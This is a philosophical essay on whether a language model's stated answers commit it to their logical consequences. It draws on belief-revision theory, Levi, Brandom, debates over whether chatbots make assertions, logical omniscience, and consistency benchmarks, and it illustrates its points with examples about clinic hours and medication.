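# Whether a language model's commitments should be closed under logical inference

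## What closure under inference means and what a language model's commitments are

A language model is a program that continues text, and most people use it as a chatbot that answers questions. Every claim it makes has consequences, which are other statements that must be true if the claim is. A set of statements is closed under inference, or deductively closed, when it contains all the consequences of its members. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's knowledge, justified beliefs or public claims ought to be closed in this sense, and the disagreement now extends to the statements that language models make.

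Suppose that a model states, in one conversation, that a certain clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday. In a second conversation it states that 3 July 2026 is a Friday. In a third, someone asks whether the clinic is open at 6 pm on 3 July 2026. If the model says no, it affirms what follows from its two earlier answers, and on this point its answers are closed. If it says "I don't know", there is a closure gap: the model has affirmed the premises and neither affirms nor denies what follows from them. If it says yes, there is a cross-answer contradiction, because the three answers cannot all be true. (The example takes for granted that a clinic which closes at 5 does not reopen for an evening session. Everyday inferences nearly always lean on something of the kind.)

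The contradiction is easy to miss because no two of the three answers conflict. A clinic that closes at 5 pm on Fridays could be open at 6 pm on 3 July if that day were a Thursday, and logic alone does not determine the day of the week. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, call such a group a minimal unsatisfiable subset, meaning that it is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one member is removed. They prove that for every N of at least 3 there is an inconsistent set of N(N−1)/2 claims in which every pair is compatible, so comparing answers two at a time cannot in general show that the whole set is consistent.

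Another of their constructions extends the problem to any number of claims. Suppose there are 100 lamps in a row, each either on or off. For each lamp after the first, one claim says that it is in the same state as the lamp before it or in the opposite state. A last claim says that lamp 100 is in the same state as lamp 1. The 100 claims are consistent exactly when the number of "opposite" claims is even. If that number is odd, any 99 of the claims can be true together, but all 100 cannot.

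### Consequence, belief bases and belief sets

A statement follows logically from others if it is true in every possible situation where they are all true, whether or not anyone has noticed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, grant that a deductive conclusion adds nothing to its premises in this strict sense, but point out that it can add a lot to what people know. Mathematicians only suspected that Fermat's last theorem was true until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, although the axioms they already accepted implied the theorem.

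For a set of statements B, logicians write Cn(B) for the set of all its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists three conditions that the operator Cn satisfies:

- Inclusion: B is part of Cn(B), so every statement is among its own consequences.
- Monotony: if A is part of B, then Cn(A) is part of Cn(B), so adding premises never removes a conclusion.
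- Iteration: Cn(Cn(B)) = Cn(B), so drawing consequences from the consequences yields nothing further.

Cn also covers at least everything that ordinary truth-functional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") can derive.

A belief set is a set K that equals its own closure, K = Cn(K). A belief base B is a set of statements that need not contain all its consequences. In the clinic example, B contains two statements, one giving the Friday closing time and one giving the date. "The clinic is closed at 6 pm on 3 July 2026" is in Cn(B) but not in B.

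Belief sets are enormous because a single statement p implies "p or q", "p or r", and so on for every other statement in the language. If the clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday, then it closes at 5 pm every Friday or employs exactly one nurse, it closes at 5 pm every Friday or employs exactly two nurses, and so on without end. *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of theories of belief change by Almeida and Casals (2026), therefore describes belief sets as infinite for any non-trivial starting beliefs, while belief bases are finite and separate what someone explicitly holds from what merely follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "Either Shakespeare wrote Hamlet or Charles Dickens wrote Hamlet" as an example of a statement that belongs to the closure but has no standing of its own, since people who believe it do so only because they believe the first half.

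The base also contains information that the closure loses. In an example from the same entry, Abe's basic beliefs are that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob's are that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their beliefs have the same closure. Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. So a complete list of a speaker's current commitments does not determine which should remain after a correction.

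### Four separate demands

"Be logical" can mean at least four things when the object is a set of statements:

- Joint consistency: the statements can all be true together.
- Closure under single-premise inference: if p is in the set and p by itself implies q, then q is in the set.
- Closure under conjunction: if p and q are both in the set, then so is "p and q".
- Full deductive closure: whatever the members imply, singly or jointly, is in the set.

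Consistency and closure are independent. The two clinic statements are consistent but not closed, and the set of all statements in the language is closed but inconsistent. In classical logic, that set is the only inconsistent belief set, because a contradiction implies everything. Many different belief bases are inconsistent, so a base can represent a model that has contradicted itself only about a clinic. The closure of that base, however, contains every statement in the language.

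Neither of the two middle demands gives full closure on its own. Closure under single-premise inference takes the model from "closes at 5 pm every Friday" to "closes at 5 pm on the first Friday of July", but it never reaches the answer about 3 July, because neither of the two original statements implies that answer alone. Closure under conjunction only joins the two statements into one long statement. Together, the two demands do reach the answer, and they give full closure for any set with at least one member. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) defines a consequence of K as a sentence implied by the conjunction of finitely many members of K. Closure under conjunction puts that conjunction into K, and closure under single-premise inference then adds whatever the conjunction implies.

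So anyone who accepts the single-premise demand but not full closure has to reject closure under conjunction. Some philosophers reject it, arguing that two statements can each be probable enough to accept while their conjunction is not.

The philosophical debate about closure mostly concerns knowledge, and its principles differ slightly from the demand that a set of commitments equal its own closure. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly formulates the single-premise version: if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q. This principle applies only to those who already believe Q, so someone who never draws the inference does not violate it. Because a closure gap does violate the demand on commitments, arguments for the knowledge principle do not support that demand without further argument.

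Closure under inference is different from the closed-world assumption, familiar from databases, which counts as false whatever the record does not contain or imply. If the clinic's published hours leave out Saturdays, a closed-world reader concludes that it does not open on Saturdays, while an open-world reader draws no conclusion. A local version treats absence as falsity only for kinds of fact that someone has declared complete, such as opening hours. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) keeps the two ideas separate in a test of language models. Its checking program first derives everything that the stated rules yield, then applies the closed-world, open-world or local assumption to what is still missing. Adding "the clinic opens on Saturdays from 9 to 12" to the record removes the closed-world conclusion, whereas adding sentences to B never removes anything from Cn(B).

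This affects how to interpret an "I don't know". It is the correct answer about Saturday for an open-world reader. If the model gives it about 6 pm on Friday 3 July, it has missed an inference under any of the three assumptions, because the answer follows from what it has already affirmed. In the tests by Belardinelli and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of 960 items correctly, but only about 62% of those in which the local rule made a missing fact count as false. Its usual error on those items was to answer "unknown", which comes from misapplying a rule about missing facts rather than from failing to deduce something from the stated facts.

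### Answers, commitments, beliefs and credences

Closure is a property of sets, so it matters what goes into the set. A stated answer is the text the model produces. Authors disagree about whether it is an assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) cites many who think chatbots assert things, along with the objection that asserting involves deciding to say something that does or does not match what one believes. The paper offers "quasi-assertion" as a name both sides could use for chatbot statements.

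A commitment is a statement that a speaker or model may be held to because of what it has affirmed. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher of language, treats commitments as statuses that speakers attribute to one another as they keep score of a conversation. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this picture to language models and argues that people keep score of the models' outputs, although the models keep no score themselves. A patient who has read all three clinic answers can object that they do not fit together, and the objection stands whatever happened inside the network. The term "commitment" is useful here because it does not presuppose a mind.

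Researchers who measure consistency already work with something close to this notion. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) give a model a file of premises and ask several related questions. An answer of "entailed" commits the model to the queried statement, "contradicted" commits it to the negation, and "unknown" commits it to neither. A set of answers passes if the commitments and the premises can all be true together. This tests joint consistency, so a model that answered "unknown" to every question would pass whenever the premises were consistent. Gaps in closure show up instead in the paper's separate count of correct labels.

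Belief is a more demanding notion. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes the claim that users learn about the world by interacting with a model from the claim that the model itself knows about the world. The second claim requires the model to have an internal state of believing, which takes more than carrying information. A printed timetable, for example, carries information about a clinic's hours without believing anything. According to the paper, an internal state can also represent the world without being a belief, because beliefs have their own standard of correctness.

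A language model's inner state can also change while its commitments stay the same. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions, in which the model secretly picks a target and answers yes or no. The paper defines a kind of drift in which the model's internal distribution over the candidates shifts to favour a new target, while every answer so far fits the old and new targets equally well. What the model "had in mind", if the phrase applies at all, has changed, but the user could find no fault with the answers.

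A credence is the strength with which a proposition is believed, expressed as a probability. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) distinguishes uncertainty that a model puts into words, as in "X might be Y", from the probability it assigns to a statement. Uncertainty put into words changes what the model is committed to, since "the clinic probably closes at 5" is a weaker claim than "the clinic closes at 5". The assigned probability may not show in the wording, and a model can flatly state something to which it gives a probability of 0.7. A version of the clinic problem also arises for credences. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probabilities can cohere within each pair of statements tested without all fitting into one joint distribution, and it tests only pairs.

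### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Training sets the network's weights, billions of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the stretch of tokens the network can process at once, which includes the instructions, the question and the rest of the conversation so far. In one run over those tokens, called a forward pass, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

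It can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). If the pass gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.2 as the first word of the answer about the clinic, sampling will produce both answers over many conversations, even with the same weights and question. Greedy decoding should prevent this. But Belardinelli and colleagues note that the outputs of models served over the internet vary slightly from run to run even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how the servers group requests and do the arithmetic.

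Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps enter the context window and feed into every later forward pass. A model that first writes "the clinic closes at 5 pm on Fridays, and 3 July 2026 is a Friday" has both premises in its context when it answers. If it must answer in one word, it can combine the premises only within a single forward pass.

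Separate conversations use the same weights but share no text. When the model is asked about 6 pm, neither of its earlier answers is in the context window, unless the product copies in notes from past conversations, as some do. Without such notes, any agreement among the three answers has to come from the weights. Salla and colleagues test the model both with and without its earlier answers. In one setup, it sees only the premises and the current question. In the other, the prompt also contains the earlier questions and answers, which is closer to how a chatbot works within a single conversation, though an early mistake can then spread to later answers.

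This mechanism does not guarantee that answers from different contexts will be consistent, and often they are not. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and found that models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step that they could reject when given that step by itself.

Findings like that describe what models infer, but they don't settle what anyone may hold a model to. Isaac Levi, a founder of the theory of belief change, made the same distinction for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a belief set contains everything someone is committed to believe, including all the consequences of their beliefs, and that people typically fall short of it. If that is right for models too, then a model that says "I don't know" in the third conversation fails to honour a commitment it already has. If a model is responsible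 only for what it has said, "I don't know" is merely unhelpful. Bounded closure is a position between these two. It makes a model responsible for consequences within a few steps of its statements, which would surely include the clinic's Friday hours. Should a model be held to the base, its full closure, or something in between?

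## Why an assertion may commit a speaker to everything that follows from it

The argument for full closure rests on Levi's distinction between what people are committed to believing and what they manage to believe. Someone who agrees to repay a loan in twelve instalments owes the total, even if they have never added it up. Levi thought of belief in a similar way. In *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, Olsson (2006) likens a "doxastic commitment", Levi's term for a commitment to believe something, to a promise to believe it, but warns that the two differ in important ways.

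### Commitment and performance

In Olsson's example, a woman believes that the French city of Nancy is south of Hamburg and has no view about where Helsinki is. She looks at a map and comes to believe that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. Her two beliefs imply that Nancy is south of Helsinki, but she doesn't notice this until later. On Levi's account, her commitments changed once, when she looked at the map. When she notices that Nancy is south of Helsinki, she comes to believe something she was already committed to believing, which Levi calls a change in performance.

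A speaker is committed to what follows from her beliefs even before she notices it. Suppose two of her beliefs together entail that Nancy is not north of Helsinki, but she hasn't drawn that conclusion. If someone asks whether Nancy might be north of Helsinki and she says that it might, she has made a mistake, and those two beliefs are enough to show it. If commitments began only when people noticed them, she would have done nothing wrong by her own standards, and people who thought less about their beliefs would be open to less criticism. Calling her lapse a failure already assumes that there was something she should have done, so missing a consequence is no evidence that she wasn't committed to it.

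Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, gives the example of Jones, who believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, though he may take a while to work it out. "Jones believes it" can therefore mean that Jones is obliged to be disposed to speak and act in certain ways, that he has some of those dispositions, or that he has displayed them, say by answering a question. Poor memory, limited computing power and emotional upset can keep Jones from fulfilling the commitment, but according to Levi none of them cancels it, and Jones is still obliged to take steps to do better.

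Levi compares a set of commitments closed under logical consequence to the equilibrium states in classical thermodynamics and in economic theories of consumer demand. His theory covers which equilibrium someone should move to after learning something, but not the psychological process of getting there. The ideal is meant to show people where their reasoning needs to improve.

Levi's argument has limited reach because his closed set contains only full beliefs. A person fully believes something, in his sense, when they rule out its being false as a serious possibility. *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* (Tamminga 2003) explains that every sentence in the set has probability 1 for the person whose set it is. Whatever follows from certainties is also certain, so closure adds no risk from that person's point of view. Claims that are merely probable are a harder case, and Levi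 disagreed about them with the philosopher Henry Kyburg. Few of a language model's answers deserve a probability of 1, but the closure view concerns what a speaker has said without qualification. A patient who reads "the clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday" sees no probability attached to it.

### Who decides what follows

Suppose Beth believes that the murderer was in the shed at midnight, that the murderer was one of the staff, that whoever was in the shed was over six feet tall, and that the butler is the only member of staff over six feet. She still insists that the butler is innocent. Her friend Ada points out that her four beliefs together imply that the butler did it. In this example, adapted from Williams's *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, Ada reveals a commitment that Beth already has. Beth can accept the conclusion or give up one of the four beliefs. She can also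 keep all four and refuse the conclusion, which Williams regards as possible but less than perfectly rational.

It is harder to say what a speaker is committed to when Ada and Beth disagree about logic. Ada wants to prove that there are irrational numbers x and y for which x^y is rational. She takes √2, which is irrational, and considers √2^√2. If that number is rational, then x = y = √2 are the numbers she needs. If it is irrational, she takes x = √2^√2 and y = √2, so that x^y = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2^2 = 2. One of the two cases must hold, so the numbers exist. Beth accepts each conditional step but follows intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every number is either rational or not rational. Is she committed to Ada's conclusion?

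On what Williams calls the externalist conception, what Beth is committed to depends on which logic is correct, whatever she thinks of it. On the internalist conception, which Williams holds is the one that matters for rationality, it depends on the logic she acknowledges. The internalist conception is difficult to apply to a language model. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's models rejected steps from their own proofs when shown those steps separately, so it is unclear which rules such a model could be said to acknowledge. Brandom's account avoids this problem because it is based on the inferences the listener accepts.

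### Keeping score

Brandom describes conversation as a "game of giving and asking for reasons". MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, explains the simplest version. Every player keeps a list of the claims to which each other player is committed, and puts a star beside those to which the player is also entitled. Players make assertions, challenge them and retract them, and after each move everyone updates their lists. Three relations between claims govern the updates:

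- Commitment-preservation: commitment to the premises counts as commitment to the conclusion.
- Entitlement-preservation: entitlement to the premises counts, by default, as entitlement to the conclusion.
- Incompatibility: commitment to one claim excludes entitlement to the other.

In MacFarlane's illustration, Tom says that boysenberries are red. Jill thinks that anything red is coloured, so she adds "boysenberries are coloured" to her list of Tom's commitments. If Tom has already said that boysenberries are blue, Jill keeps both colour claims on the list and stars neither. She then applies the same rules to each commitment she adds.

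The step from "red" to "coloured" is what Brandom calls a material inference. It is good because of what the two words mean, and it can fail if other adjectives replace them. Olsson's example is of the same type. The logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" is not enough to derive the fact about Nancy and Helsinki from the two facts about Hamburg. A formal proof would need two more premises: if A is north of B, then B is south of A; and if A is south of B and B is south of C, then A is south of C. A logician can always add such premises to the belief base and go on using Cn. Brandom holds that speakers who know what "north" and "south" mean don't need them.

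For commitments, scorekeeping produces something similar to deductive closure, since Jill keeps adding consequences to Tom's list until her rules yield nothing new. If she accepts every valid inference, the list will contain all of Cn(B), where B is the set of things Tom has said, plus whatever follows by meaning alone. If she doesn't accept every valid inference, the list may leave out part of Cn(B). Two listeners can therefore keep different scores for the same speaker.

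Entitlement differs from Cn more sharply, because a further statement can remove an entitlement, whereas adding a premise to B never removes anything from Cn(B). Jill may take "boysenberries are red" to entitle Tom to "boysenberries are edible", but only while he is not committed to anything incompatible with it. Likewise, in the clinic example, a patient can reasonably hold the model to "closed at 6 pm this Friday" until the model mentions an evening session.

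MacFarlane points out an odd result of letting the listener's inferences set the score. Suppose Jill knows that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, but Tom does not. Under Brandom's rules, she treats Tom as entitled to "Hesperus is bright" whenever he is entitled to "Phosphorus is bright", although Tom has no reason to connect them. Similarly, a user who privately knows that Dr Shah's clinic is the one on Mill Street could hold a chatbot to claims about Mill Street that rest partly on his own information. It seems fairer to count only what follows from what the model itself has affirmed, together with the meanings of the words.

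### What a commitment to a consequence requires

Every claim has infinitely many consequences, so if a commitment were a duty to assert them all, nobody could fulfil it. MacFarlane adds that trying would be bad conversation, because cooperative speakers leave obvious consequences unsaid. He reads Brandom as avoiding the difficulty by treating a commitment as part of a score, like a strike in baseball. A strike doesn't itself oblige a batter to do anything, but a batter with three strikes has to leave the plate. Similarly, participants in a conversation may sanction anyone who has commitments without the matching entitlements. Levi does describe commitments as obligations, but similarly undemanding ones. People have some obligation to fulfil their commitments "when requested", and to look for ways to improve when they can't.

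A model that never mentions the clinic's hours on 3 July has therefore done nothing wrong. It has to address them only when someone asks, and even then it need not affirm the consequence. MacFarlane repeats the philosopher Gilbert Harman's warning that when a claim leads to an unwelcome conclusion, the right response may be to take back the claim. The model could say that the clinic is closed at 6 pm, or that it was wrong about the Friday hours. On the closure view, it would be wrong to answer "I don't know" while still holding to both premises.

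A weaker norm would allow a speaker to answer "I don't know" when asked about a consequence of what they have asserted. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), which presents recent work by Ulf Hlobil and Brandom, gives two readings of the claim that some premises imply a conclusion. On the first, the premises together are a good reason for the conclusion. On the second, it is incoherent to accept all the premises while rejecting the conclusion. Someone who says "I don't know" has not rejected anything. If incoherence is all that matters, a model is at fault when its answers contradict each other, but not when it accepts some premises and fails to accept what follows from them. A defender of closure therefore has to show why silence about a consequence can be as objectionable as denying it.

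### Why people who rely on answers need the consequences

The most practical argument is that people combine the answers they get. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* begins with a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris". Users rely on that answer to plan trips and update their beliefs, and they infer from it that Paris is in France and that Lyon is not the capital. They use the answer as a premise, and it would be useless to them as a premise if nobody could infer anything from it.

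Suppose a model tells a woman that a cold remedy contains ibuprofen, and later that people with stomach ulcers should not take ibuprofen. She has an ulcer, so she avoids the remedy. If she then asks whether she can take it and the model answers "I don't know", she has to wonder which earlier answer was unreliable, and she can't tell. The earlier answers may both have been reliable, and the model may merely have failed to put them together. In that case, "I don't know" misled her about how well supported the conclusion that she should avoid the remedy is. A speaker who will not stand behind a conclusion should have qualified one of the premises when asserting it, for example by saying that the remedy may contain ibuprofen.

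People usually check a claim by deriving something from it that they can observe. Closure is therefore still needed if people follow Leighton's own advice to treat a model's outputs in high-stakes settings as suggestions that need human verification. A patient can check "the clinic closes at 5 pm every Friday" by turning up at 5.30 on a Friday. If the receptionist is still booking people in, the claim is wrong. But this counts against the speaker only if the speaker was committed to the clinic being closed at 5.30, which follows from the claim. A speaker committed only to the exact words could admit that the clinic was open at 5.30, and that this contradicts a consequence of the claim, and still keep the claim.

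This argument is most persuasive for consequences that users will actually draw, like the one about the cold remedy, so it would justify only some form of bounded closure. Its defenders can extend it because valid inference never leads from truths to a falsehood. If a consequence ten steps away is false, at least one of the premises is false, and everyone who relied on the premises was relying on an error, whether or not anyone had taken the ten steps. There is also no obvious limit on the number of steps to consider, since a person may take only one, but a program that collects thousands of answers in a database can take many more. I think the extension shows that a false remote consequence always counts against what the speaker said. It doesn't show that the speaker should be able to state the consequence on request, and a user who gets "I don't know" in reply to a ten-step question has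 much less reason to feel misled than the woman with the ulcer.

### Whether undertaking a commitment must make a difference

Olsson is not satisfied with Levi's distinction. Levi introduced it partly to answer philosophers who regard beliefs as mere dispositions to speak and behave. If they are right, people lack the control over their beliefs needed to justify changing them. Levi replied that people do control their commitments. Olsson answers that a theory of commitments is "empty" unless committing to believe something makes a person at least somewhat likelier to believe it. These philosophers would presumably deny that deciding to believe has this effect, so Levi's reply partly begs the question against them.

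For language models, the answer to this objection depends on whether the statements occur in the same conversation. Within one conversation, affirming the premises can make the model more likely to affirm the conclusion, because it processes its earlier answers along with the new question. Affirming them has no such effect across separate conversations without shared notes, because giving an answer does not change the model's weights. Leighton makes the same point about corrections, noting that a model that apologises for calling Sydney the capital of Australia may repeat the error as soon as the conversation is reset.

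Levi could reply that a speaker who fails to meet a commitment still has it and is obliged to improve. A model can't retrain itself between conversations, but its developer can retrain it, and the company that deploys it can give it notes of earlier answers or a program that checks new answers against old ones. The obligation to improve then falls on the developer and the company. This changes Levi's theory, in which the one who has the commitment is also the one who should do better.

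A defender of scorekeeping can reply differently. A promise still binds someone who has forgotten making it, and those who relied on it can still complain. Likewise, the patient can use her list of what the model has told her to see which answers cannot all be right and when to be suspicious, whether or not the list affects the model's next answer. Olsson's point still applies to the practice as a whole. If models' answers in different conversations were as unrelated as successive throws of a die, keeping score of them would be pointless. The practice is worthwhile only to the extent that models keep to what they have said, which has to be measured.

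### Whether a model can undertake a commitment at all

The other objection is that only speakers who can be responsible for their commitments have them, and that a language model is not such a speaker. This objection draws on a debate about whether models make assertions. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, sorts theories of assertion by how they distinguish it from other kinds of saying: by the norms that govern it, its effects, its causes, or the commitments that accompany it. A model could count as asserting on one theory but not on another.

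*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) sets out the case that chatbots make assertions. Part of a chatbot's function is to inform people. Chatbots also seem to shift between stating, asking, warning and telling stories, and worries about their "hallucinations" make sense only if some of their outputs present things as facts. Like people who assert something, they often defend a claim when challenged, explain it, avoid contradicting it in the next sentence and retract it when shown that it is wrong. If this amounts to genuine assertion, users who attribute commitments to a model are correct.

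Williams and Bayne nevertheless find the objections serious. Assertion seems to require that speakers understand their words, can have beliefs and intentions, and perhaps keep track of what their listeners think. Whether models have beliefs is a separate dispute. Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025) makes the objection closest to scorekeeping, that a speaker can assert only if its listeners can sanction it. As Williams and Bayne report this view, listeners must be able to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first condition, since people track how reliable and consistent they are. Some may meet the second, because developers train them on human ratings. None meets the third. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After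 enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but nobody can sanction it, because nothing is at stake for it.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* reaches a similar conclusion on ethical grounds. It argues that asserting, in the fullest sense, requires a kind of respect for the listener, and that anyone who shows this respect is owed it in return. It holds that people do not owe this respect to present-day models, so the models must not show it and therefore cannot assert in that sense. Readers who are unsure what people owe to models will find the argument less decisive.

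Cappelen and Dever would instead revise the theories of assertion, removing whatever is specific to humans until some notion of assertion fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have not produced such a theory or shown that it would be better than the existing ones.

A second family of views assigns the assertion to someone else. Philip Nickel compared machine speech to an errand in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but he makes the request and is responsible for it. If a clinic puts a chatbot on its website, the clinic clearly has the father's role. This version of the proxy view may support closure more strongly than any other, because the same clinic is responsible for every conversation and a patient can put all the answers on one list under its name. The view works less well for a general-purpose chatbot answering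 a question about ulcers. Williams and Bayne object that in typical conversations there is no clear candidate for the person whose assertion it is, and Nickel allowed that perhaps nobody is responsible.

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters", borderline cases comparable to children who are still learning to talk. Adults hold small children to what they say, within limits. A parent might object if a child says that all the biscuits are gone and then that there is one left, but would be unlikely to hold the child to a conclusion that takes five steps to reach. If the comparison is apt, it supports bounded closure better than full closure.

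Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that chatbots only simulate assertion. Sambrotta also relies on Brandom, but draws the opposite lesson. On this reading, when we treat someone's words as correct or incorrect, we take the speaker to have made a commitment and to be answerable for it. Models have learned which words tend to follow which, but Sambrotta considers this a different kind of norm from the norms of inference, and concludes that models lack even a child's partial grasp of inferential norms. Users treat the outputs as if a responsible agent had produced them, which Sambrotta compares to a game of make-believe with the chatbot as a prop.

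If Sambrotta is right, a user who attributes a commitment to the model is making a move in that game. But the woman with the ulcer is not playing it, and whether the remedy harms her does not depend on how philosophers classify the sentence she read. Brandom's order of explanation gives her some support, because it starts with the listener. On MacFarlane's account, Brandom first explains what it is to attribute a commitment, and then explains the commitment as whatever is attributed. However, attributing a commitment is partly a readiness to impose sanctions, so Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer is relevant again. She can stop using the model, post a bad review or sue, but all of these sanctions fall on people rather than on the model.

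Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the ability to track norms and adjust to them, from norm-responsibility, the ability to recognise norms as binding on oneself. He thinks models have only the first. He argues that writing out a chain of thought or retrieving notes from earlier sessions does not give them the second, because a model can have its old statements in front of it without treating them as its own. On his view, models' outputs are "commitment-apt", meaning they can serve as claims in a conversation, but the commitments belong to humans. Developers answer for how they trained the model, deployers for where and with what safeguards they use it, and users for how far they trusted it. The patient who combined two answers and found the clinic shut may therefore have a complaint against the developer or the clinic, but she could be partly responsible if the website had told her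 to ring first.

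## Why commitments may be limited to what was said and its short consequences

Nobody could write out everything that follows from a model's statements, no matter who is responsible for them. On the finite view, a speaker is committed only to what it has said and perhaps to what follows in a few steps. Arguments for this view concern either the limits of reasoners or what happens when speakers contradict or correct themselves.

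### Logical omniscience and clutter

An agent that believes every consequence of its beliefs is logically omniscient. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 logic of belief describes such agents, as does any theory that represents beliefs as a set closed under logical inference. Such an agent would have believed Fermat's last theorem as soon as it accepted the axioms behind Wiles's proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls logical omniscience clearly unrealistic and defends it only as an idealisation that keeps the logic simple. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected that it is not a harmless simplification, because an omniscient agent would have no reason to compute anything. People compute to find out what their information implies.

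The number of consequences grows quickly even for small subjects. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) notes that n basic statements, each true or false, can be combined into 2^(2^n) statements that differ in meaning. Suppose a model has said whether each of five basic statements about a clinic is true, such as that it closes at 5 or that it has parking. Half of the possible combined statements then follow from what it has said. That is 2^31, or more than two billion, even counting equivalent sentences as one. With ten basic statements, the number is about 9 × 10^307.

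Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people shouldn't add all these consequences to their beliefs even where they could, because time and memory are limited and trivial conclusions are clutter. Someone who believes that the clinic closes at 5 could infer that it closes at 5 or 6, that it closes at 5 or 7, and so on, but would gain nothing by it. Harman held that people have a reason to infer what a belief implies only if they also have some interest in whether the conclusion is true.

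Levi could accept all of this, because on his account a commitment doesn't have to be stored in memory, and failing to think of a consequence doesn't cancel it. The objections from omniscience and clutter therefore count against full closure only if speakers can't be at fault for failing to do the impossible. Levi thinks they can be, since he asks only that people try to improve. But on his view even a careful speaker always fails to meet infinitely many commitments, and a complaint that applies to every speaker doesn't help a patient choose between two chatbots. If commitments stop at short consequences, a careful model can meet all of them, so unmet commitments distinguish careless models from careful ones.

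### What one contradiction does to a closed set

The second argument for the finite view is that speakers contradict themselves. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, a result known as explosion. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998), a paper on how logicians can debate whether some contradictions are true, sets out the standard proof. Suppose a model has said in one conversation that the clinic is open at 6 pm on 3 July 2026, and in another that it is not. The proof then runs as follows:

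1. The clinic is open at 6 pm on 3 July (first answer).
2. The clinic is open at 6 pm on 3 July, or ibuprofen is safe for people with stomach ulcers (from 1, because an "or" statement is true if either half is).
3. The clinic is not open at 6 pm on 3 July (second answer).
4. Ibuprofen is safe for people with stomach ulcers (from 2 and 3, because the first half of 2 is false).

Logicians call the inference in line 2 Addition and the one in line 4 Disjunctive Syllogism. The same two inferences would let us derive that ibuprofen is unsafe for people with ulcers, or any other statement. If the model's commitments were closed under classical logic, contradicting itself once about opening hours would commit it to every statement and its negation. Any two models that had each contradicted themselves once would have the same commitments, so a user would learn nothing by keeping track of them.

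A closed set also doesn't help with repairing a contradiction. In the original clinic case, any two of the answers about the Friday hours, the date and the evening opening are consistent, but all three together are not. A calendar confirms the date, so either the Friday hours or the evening opening has to go, and a call to the clinic would settle which. Hansson, who developed the theory of belief bases, calls this kind of repair consolidation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has no plausible counterpart for closed sets, because all distinctions are lost once a set contains every statement. If one model contradicts itself about a clinic and another contradicts itself about ulcers, a method that looks only at their closed sets has to repair both in the same way.

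Explosion might be too brief to matter if Wilfrid Hodges is right that people cannot hold beliefs they recognise as inconsistent, though Krabbe asks whether it is true that nobody ever knowingly does so. Hodges's claim applies only after someone has pointed out the inconsistency. On Levi's account, the commitments, and therefore the explosion, begin before anyone notices it. A chatbot may have given the two inconsistent answers to different users, and nobody may ever compare them.

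The other reply is to change the logic. Some logicians block the proof by rejecting Disjunctive Syllogism, but people rely on that inference all the time. For example, a patient who hears that the nurse works on Tuesdays or Thursdays, and then that she doesn't work on Tuesdays, will come on a Thursday. Explosion rules out closing an inconsistent record under classical logic, but not under a weaker logic that blocks the proof, and closure under a weaker logic could still add infinitely many statements.

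### Commitment stores

The Australian logician Charles Hamblin worked with lists of commitments that need not be closed under logical inference. His book *Fallacies* (1970) described what he called dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) explains that such a system is a dialogue, or a family of dialogues, with rules, in which the participants speak in turn. Each participant has a commitment store, a running record of what that person has said or conceded. Pavlova quotes Hamblin's remark that logic itself can be regarded as a set of conventions for dialogue. On that approach, the rules of the conversation determine whether a consequence belongs in someone's store, and those rules can differ between conversations.

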